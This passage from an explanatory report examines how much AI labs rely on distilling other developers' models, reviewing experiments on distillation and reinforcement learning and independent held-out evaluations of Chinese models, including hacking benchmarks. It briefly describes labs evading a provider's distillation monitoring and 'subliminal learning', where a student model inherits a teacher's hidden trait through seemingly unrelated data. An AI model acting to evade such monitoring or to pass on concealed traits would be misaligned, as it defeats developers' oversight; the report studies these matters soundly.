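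Labs can also keep using data they already have. After Anthropic closes its accounts, Alibaba still has its earlier exchanges with Claude and can train several more models on them. Its current models can also write training examples for the next ones, passing on whatever they learned from Claude. The test therefore measures how much a lab needs fresh outputs, but not how good its models would be if it had never trained on another developer's outputs, which is closer to independent capability.

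It is also uncertain how much access the labs have lost. Anthropic can measure only the extraction that it recognises. If some labs have found a route that it doesn't monitor, the true reduction is smaller than 90%. The figure also concerns reasoning, and a lab may still be able to collect ordinary answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, which shows a substantial effort to block them but doesn't measure how much still gets through.

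The test would work better if all the leading providers tightened their defences at about the same time. This has become more likely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Even then, a lab would lose access only to the best teacher models, because it could use open-weight ones instead.

Models released in the first few weeks after a change like this would reveal little, because the labs would have collected most of the data beforehand. Fudan University thinks Americans exaggerate the role of distillation, but it still expects restrictions to raise the cost of late-stage training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data in the short term. In the longer term, it expects the restrictions to push Chinese labs to innovate faster. An analyst would therefore need several later releases from each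 lab to tell a temporary setback from a lasting one.

A growing lag would be more informative than a steady one. If several labs fell behind in the skills they had been training with Claude's outputs, while similar labs kept pace, the most likely explanation would be that they had depended on Claude. If no lab fell behind, they might never have needed Claude, or they might have switched to another model's outputs.

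## Experiments on what fine-tuning and distillation add

A lab that loses access to one teacher model can switch to another, so changes in access show only roughly how much the teacher contributed. Researchers can isolate the effect of training more clearly with open-weight models, because they can start from the same base model, change one part of the training and compare the results. Most of these experiments use base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the disputed models. They also mostly measure performance in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

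### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same base

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, coding and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its much larger reasoning model.

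| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy did better on every test. AIME has only 30 problems, so its lead there amounts to fewer than eight, but it also had a large lead in programming, of 17 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, scored 50.0% on AIME, so DeepSeek's reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have been unusually weak.

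The comparison leaves out the resources DeepSeek needed to develop R1, the teacher. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning alone on V3's base, which is about 20 times as large as the Qwen base. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME over 10,400 steps, while similar training without a teacher brought the Qwen base to 47.0%.

DeepSeek's early attempts on two smaller bases, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. The models wrote longer answers but began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Size can't fully explain the failures, because DeepSeek later reported success with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this base because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI's o1, so it couldn't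 have learned from the outputs of the first reasoning models.

### What 1,000 examples can do

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the cheapest way to turn an existing model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. Then they cut the set to 1,000:

1. They removed questions with technical errors or bad formatting.
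2. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. They picked questions from 50 different subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that would cost about $14. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then used budget forcing, in which software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. This raised the score to 56.7%.

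The researchers' automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the student probably learned to work through a problem at length and check itself more than it learned any particular mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later work by one of the researchers, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights.

These results show roughly where the 72.6% that DeepSeek reached by distillation came from. Alibaba's fine-tuned model already scored 26.7%. A large reinforcement learning run with no teacher reached 47.0%, about 20 points more, and the remaining 26 points or so depended on R1. This breakdown is approximate because DeepSeek started from the raw base model, while Muennighoff and colleagues started from the fine-tuned version. Another lab might also get more from reinforcement learning.

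A small lab with a result like s1 has shown that it can choose data well. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, the AIME results were around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000. But the lab hasn't shown that it can pretrain a base model, run large-scale reinforcement learning or produce such examples without Gemini. The $14 excludes the cost of generating the examples and of failed experiments. If a start-up's main evidence of skill is a reasoning model with an AIME score in the fifties, an analyst should remember that a university team reached that score by training another developer's model for half an hour on examples produced with Gemini.

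### What limits a student

Earlier research on distillation was much less encouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on a closed model's answers improved their style and instruction following, but did little for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid human judges had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model.

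The results from R1 and s1 overturned the finding about coding and problem solving. The newer student models learned from long worked solutions and started from much stronger base models, but these experiments don't separate the effects of the two. Another conclusion from 2023 has held up better, that a group can cheaply copy the behaviour of another group's model if their base models are equally good. The evidence for s1 fits this well, since its base model could already do more than its scores suggested.

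*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measures how good a student becomes when it learns from a teacher's probabilities, which is distillation in the older sense. The student's loss L_S, measured on real data, depends on four quantities:

L_S ≈ f(N_S, D_S, N_T, D_T)

where N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and N_T and D_T are the same quantities for the teacher. A better teacher usually helps at first. Eventually the student stops improving and then gets worse, because the teacher has become too strong for it, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. A lab can't keep improving a small model just by finding a better teacher.

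Whether distillation beats training from scratch depends largely on who pays for the teacher. Suppose a lab wants to train a student with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, the costs are:

- training the student: 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP
- running the teacher on the student's data: 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP
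- training the teacher: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A lab that trains the teacher just for this student uses about 24 times as much compute as the student's own training needs. It would usually do better to use that compute to train the student from scratch on more data. Training the teacher takes the most compute, but the lab can skip this step if the teacher already exists, or spread the compute across many students. Even then, the advantage of distillation shrinks as the compute budget grows, because a small network trained on enough data approaches the best performance its size allows, with or without a teacher.

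A lab that distils another company's frontier model is in the favourable position because someone else has paid to train the teacher. The student's success is therefore poor evidence that the lab could afford to create both models. The scaling law doesn't give a forecast for labs that buy answers through an API, because they don't get the teacher's probabilities.

### Gains from random rewards

Even without a teacher model, a lab can get credit for what the base model contributed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points. The score rose by about 24 points when they rewarded incorrect answers and by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct ones.

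Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse under random rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research.

The explanation that Shao and colleagues favour comes from a detail of the training method. DeepSeek and many others use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets an advantage,

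Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. To keep training stable, GRPO also clips each change: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, the attempt stops pushing it further.

Suppose the upper limit is a relative increase of 20%. A rare token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%. A common token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so it never reaches the limit. *Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 conference version, argues that this asymmetry can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are meaningless. One of Qwen's existing habits was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

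If that is right, it should be possible to bring out the habit without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the same team, describes a prompt with no useful content that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Alibaba's default prompt. A company that reported only the scores before and after reinforcement learning could therefore claim an improvement that its customers might have got by changing the prompt.

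Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems in training. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that meaningless rewards push Qwen towards retrieving memorized answers.

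Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a more basic objection, that several papers measured the original models badly. They argue that an improvement in reasoning should at least beat the original model's performance with a few worked examples in its prompt. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, partly because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families and argues that clipping is too weak to explain them. It also reports that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model.

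*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. The study used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems at first. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

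An analyst who subtracts the base model's score from the final score would credit the modifier with 5 points in one case and 51.5 in the other, although the training was the same. The difference was already in the base models, but an ordinary test couldn't detect it. Mao and colleagues found that early OLMo checkpoints hardly responded even to correct rewards, that later ones responded to correct rewards but not random ones, and that both kinds of reward could work after the developers began adding task-focused data near the end of training.

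They also gave two checkpoints identical sets of saved attempts and identical random rewards. The earlier checkpoint had been trained on nearly 3.9 trillion tokens and the later one on only 5 billion more, but the later one gained more on average with either set. Its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier checkpoint never got above 14.0%. Results varied greatly between runs, so a lab could report an impressive score by publishing only its best run.

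A lab that claims to have improved a base model can make the claim more credible by using a random-reward control, a well-prompted baseline and test problems written after the base model's release. None of these takes much skill, and if a report omits them, it is unclear how much the lab added.

### More frequent success or new abilities

The next question is whether reinforcement learning can take a borrowed base beyond what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

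pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Training has raised its average pass@1 from 5% to 45% but lowered its average pass@64 from 96% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained model when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

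With enough attempts, a model can guess a correct numerical answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had given at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly. The coding results are also unlikely to reflect guessing, since a program has very little chance of passing a full set of tests by luck.

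By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given, so it could solve problems that the base apparently couldn't. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would hardly ever find, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model finding them itself.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a more exact version of this limit. In its experiments, a model learned a new action only after it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action won, and the researchers could calculate the required number before training. GRPO's formula makes the reason clear. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. With 16 attempts per problem, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the chance of at least one success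 is:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

This explains why a few borrowed examples can be so valuable before reinforcement learning begins. Raising a model's success rate from 0.1% to 1% hardly changes its test score, but it gives the model nearly ten times as many groups to learn from.

Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. Their models were small and their training runs were short by the standards of a large lab, and they suggest that larger runs or tasks with many steps might change the result. Later work partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each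 of them at least once in 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers, though longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed a Qwen model's probabilities most before its first complete calculation, and less while it carried out the solution. So the training seems to affect mainly how the model begins a problem.

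Some evidence points the other way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that on new arithmetic problems, correct rewards could take Qwen beyond its Max@16 score, which counts the best of 16 attempts. That score is much easier to beat than one based on the 128 or 256 attempts that Yue and colleagues used, so the two findings are compatible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues and argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's range.

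The answer also depends on the size of the base model. For agentic tasks, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training widened the range of tasks that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could complete, because it taught them basic skills such as writing a valid request to a software tool. The largest models in the study lost more tasks than they gained. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model select good answers where the base already succeeds, and may add new behaviour at the edge of what the base can do.

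Making success more frequent still matters a lot for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step coding task right 95% of the time, it finishes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar difference between base and post-trained versions of two Chinese models. The base models could already do several parts of a programmer's work, such as editing and testing, but the post-trained versions did them more consistently and finished more often. The comparison used different software for each version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

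In the same way, Composer 2's reliability could be Cursor's own achievement even if most of the underlying solutions were already in Moonshot's base.

### The same training on different bases

Experiments that apply one method to several base models give an analyst the most direct estimate of how much of the resulting model's capability comes from its base. DeepSeek's paper describes one such experiment, in which the company fine-tuned six models on the same 800,000 examples.

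| Base family | Parameters | AIME 2024 after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |

The results range from 28.9% to 72.6%, even though the teacher, the data and the lab were the same in every row. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows, labeled with two different company names, might easily conclude that one company was much more skilled. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters also did slightly worse than the Qwen model with less than half as many.

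*DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares ways of choosing and weighting the problems for reinforcement learning. With uniform sampling, Qwen bases with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters averaged 37.3, 49.8 and 59.4, respectively, while a Llama base with 3 billion parameters averaged 13.2. More sophisticated methods raised or lowered these averages by less than two points. A lab could therefore gain much more by switching from Llama to Qwen at 3 billion parameters (over 20 points) than by improving its selection of problems, though the gap between bases includes any difference that existed before training.

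Base quality mattered less in an experiment with a narrower goal. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter coding models on the same 100,000 examples designed to stop them from inventing code that doesn't exist. All three gained between 15 and 35 points on the target test. The researchers conclude that the useful information was in the data, not in a particular base. Since they made the examples with the help of frontier models, some of the credit belongs to those models' developers. Not all of the gains carried over to other tests, where one of the bases was already strong.

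*ANDES* (2026), an automated tool that creates training data to suit a chosen test, falls between these results. It brought SmolLM3-3B to an average of 31.9%, Gemma3-4B to 31.0% and Qwen3-4B to 40.2%. Even with most of the human judgement removed, choosing Qwen came with an advantage of about eight points over the next best model.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) challenges the view that most of a model's ability comes from its base. Its researchers used mathematics and coding data to heavily fine-tune models with and without pretraining. The models without pretraining did not fail completely, although they should have if fine-tuning only unlocked what pretraining had put there. The paper concludes that most of their disadvantage came from a worse starting point for fine-tuning, not from a lack of specific knowledge. The modifier isn't necessarily responsible for the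 result, though, because if the fine-tuning data includes enough solutions from another model, that teacher model could account for more of the score than the base does.

Published comparisons probably overstate how much post-training adds to an average base model, because researchers tend to choose bases that respond well to it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), for example, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the task after reinforcement learning. That choice suited a study of how a learned strategy fails on new kinds of problems.

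For a model built on a known open base, the simplest check is to run the unmodified base on the same tests. *Thomson* (2026) reports this comparison for Thomson-1.0-Large, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The modified model averaged 71.9 on a single pass. Unmodified Qwen averaged 71.2 with four passes per question, which had raised its score by 6.1 points, so its single-pass average was 65.1. The developer's training therefore added 6.8 points and removed the need for extra passes to reach Qwen's four-pass score. That is a useful improvement, but anyone who downloaded Qwen could already get about nine-tenths of the modified model's score.

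### Why the student needs its own attempts

Reinforcement learning gives outsiders some of their best evidence that a lab has skills of its own. The standard methods use on-policy training, in which, as Yue and colleagues explain, every attempt comes from the current version of the model. Training has to reinforce the model's own habits that lead to success, and a solution from another source may contain steps that the model would almost never take. The model's old attempts also become less useful as it changes, so it has to keep generating new ones.

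A lab therefore can't use a teacher's answers as a substitute for its own reinforcement learning run. It needs owned or rented chips to generate attempts, software to check them, and a system that repeatedly sends updated weights back to those chips. R1-Zero made 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in total, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The reported totals for Inkling and Beam are several times higher. If they are accurate, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI can both run large training systems, whatever they borrowed beforehand.

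The argument has limits, because a stronger model can still write the problems or grade the answers, as Anthropic alleges Claude did for DeepSeek. Fresh attempts also aren't strictly necessary. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the later OLMo checkpoint learned from the earlier one's attempts, but it gained an average of only 4.5 points, compared with 13.7 from its own.

A lab can also train a good model without reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it distilled its own model into Qwen. That strategy works as long as there is a better model to copy. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. So a lab that has only distilled may look as capable today as one that has run its own reinforcement learning, but it would have much more to learn if it lost access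 to the model it copies.

### Which traits a student inherits

Distillation can pass on a teacher model's habits as well as its abilities, so shared habits may help analysts identify the teacher. For instance, a model that refuses to discuss the same political topics as DeepSeek may have learned from DeepSeek. An experiment by the San Francisco company CTGT, reported by Semafor, shows why the absence of such a habit is only weak evidence that a model didn't learn from a particular teacher.

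CTGT trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. It then compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention China. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The student generally hadn't inherited the teacher's censorship. For example, when asked about the detention of Uyghurs, the teacher claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the student described internment-type facilities.

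The study covers only one teacher and one student, and CTGT doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. The financial examples may have contained too little political content to pass it on. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers think the practice is safe, although it told Semafor that its commercial products don't use Chinese models. Still, an analyst shouldn't rule out a Chinese teacher model just because a lab's model talks freely about Tiananmen Square.

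A student model can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The researchers got the same effect with code and mathematical reasoning, even after removing every reference to the trait.

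The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base, or bases that behaved almost identically. This is probably because models with a shared base store the same behaviours in the same weights, so a student that adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. In a different base, the same numbers would change unrelated weights. This matters for provenance because abilities can transfer between different bases. Training on R1's outputs improved mathematics in both Qwen and Llama models, although neither shared R1's base.

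A hidden preference that passes between two models is therefore a hint, though a weak one so far, that they share a base and not just a teacher. According to Nature Asia, the traits in the study were simple, such as favourite animals, and the mechanism is still unclear. The title of a later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is correct, a lab that trained all its model's weights might leave no such trace, even if it had borrowed both the base and the teacher.

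## Independent evaluations on unpublished tasks

A student model can learn its teacher's answers to well-known benchmarks along with its habits. A lab that collects millions of replies from another company's model will probably collect some replies to benchmark questions. It may also train on published benchmark questions directly, by accident or to raise its scores. In both cases, its model will do better on those benchmarks than on similar tasks it wasn't trained on, and an analyst who trusts the scores will overestimate even the model's present capability. Analysts therefore use held-out tests, whose tasks the developer couldn't have trained on.

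Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of a public test and can solve 60% of the other questions. It scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68% on the public test but 60% on an equally difficult held-out one. In practice, nobody can make two tests exactly equal in difficulty, so one model's drop is weak evidence of tuning. A harder held-out test would lower every model's score, so a more useful sign is that one lab's model drops further than its rivals' models.

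Testing a closed model can also expose unpublished tasks, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle keep them. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

### From scores to a lag in months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and assumes that

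P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by ten. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

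V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time (odds of 14 to 1).

The same gap in ability looks much smaller on tasks that are very easy or very hard:

| Task | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
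|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 1% | 12% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of all three kinds of task, V4-Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 69%. A 19-point gap can therefore come from a 14-fold difference in odds on every task. If nearly all the tasks were easy, the two averages would be almost the same.

The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. That isn't quite true of V4-Pro, which is close to the leading models in mathematics and science but far behind in cybersecurity, so its score of 800 falls between its abilities in those areas. CAISI gives equal weight to mathematics, natural science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. If it had tested only mathematics and science, V4-Pro would have looked about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

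CAISI converts ability into a lag by plotting each model's ability against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line through the models that beat every earlier model from that country. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one.

### DeepSeek V4-Pro

By the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. By CAISI's tests, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of the scores behind that judgement are:

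| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
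| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI built PortBench and has not published the tasks. In each task, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is why they are called "semi-private."

V4-Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a held-out one. Tuning to the public test could explain the wider gap, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell just as far between the two tests as V4-Pro did, from 73% to 41%. Unless OpenAI had also tuned its small model to SWE-Bench Verified, a simpler explanation is that weaker models can do many of the public test's tasks, while PortBench separates weak models from strong ones. DeepSeek could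 have reported its scores honestly and still given a flattering impression by using tests like SWE-Bench Verified.

V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. So the choice of subjects, as well as the use of unpublished tasks, made CAISI's tests harder on DeepSeek.

CAISI has a political brief, which is a reason to check its choices. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary said that American AI "dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. For V4-Pro, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported that V4-Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4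 mini on five of seven benchmarks. All this makes deliberate cherry-picking unlikely, though the tests could still happen to suit American models.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it lower. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, at 43.8%, but the standard errors are around five points, so the two Chinese models are effectively tied.

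GLM-5.2 did better on other tests. It scored 98.6% on the AIME-style mathematics test, compared with 97.1% for Opus 4.8, and 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87.1% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of GLM-5.2's release. CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers, so nobody could have secretly passed its questions to another company's model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did this with some of its customers' requests.

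Moonshot's Kimi K3 was harder to test because its weights weren't due until 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation four days earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few hacking tests.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code it likes on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76%.

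K3 never reached the final stage in 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. With only 41 tasks, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, which would still be far below the leading models' average.

The 76% average is well above the highest ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, which was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The difference must reflect stronger models, a different setup or both. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two evaluations, which suggests that the setup changed at least a little.

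The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one success shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected networks.

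These results contrast with Moonshot's own. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The joint evaluation covered only hacking, so it doesn't contradict those scores. But it shows that an analyst shouldn't assume K3 is near the frontier at a task just because it is near the frontier at coding and mathematics.

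### Do distilled models generalise worse?

Some people think distillation explains these gaps. In April 2026, the White House said in a memo that models built by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on select benchmarks. Kratsios, who signed the memo, called such models "fragile foundations", according to TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*. If he is right, a poor result on a held-out test is evidence that a lab relied on distillation.

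Early research on distillation supported this view, but students of DeepSeek's R1 later improved at problem-solving too, at least on public tests.

The day after the memo, Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested models on ten break-in scenarios that used unpublished vulnerabilities his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1.

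Ten scenarios are too few for a precise ranking. The result is also hard to reconcile with the official tests, in which the newer GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. If Lebovic used the public version of Opus 4.6, its filters may have reduced its performance, whereas CAISI tested several American models with the developer's external filters switched off. It's also unproven that GLM-5.1 learned from Opus 4.6, which had been out for only two months.

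Still, if the allegation is true, Lebovic's result shows that a student can beat its teacher on unseen tasks. Reinforcement learning after distillation could explain this.

Another of his results suggests that distillation is a poor explanation. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did very badly on the same scenarios despite good public scores, while Qwen 3.6 Plus did well. Anthropic claims that Alibaba trained both generations on Claude's outputs. If so, distillation can't explain why only Qwen 3.6 Plus generalised.

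The Decoder offers a more specific theory about Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of general code but few exploits. A model trained on it could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks and still be weak at hacking. The article presents the K3 results as support for the allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable.

The mechanism is plausible, but K3's scores could also mean that Moonshot did little training on exploits of any kind. Two of CAISI's findings also fit the mechanism poorly. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are far behind on PortBench, which involves translating programs into another language, a task Anthropic's filters aren't meant to block. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model at hacking but only a six-month-old model overall. If filters on a teacher's answers were holding Z.ai back, GLM-5.2 should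 have been furthest behind at hacking.

Several other explanations could produce the same gaps.

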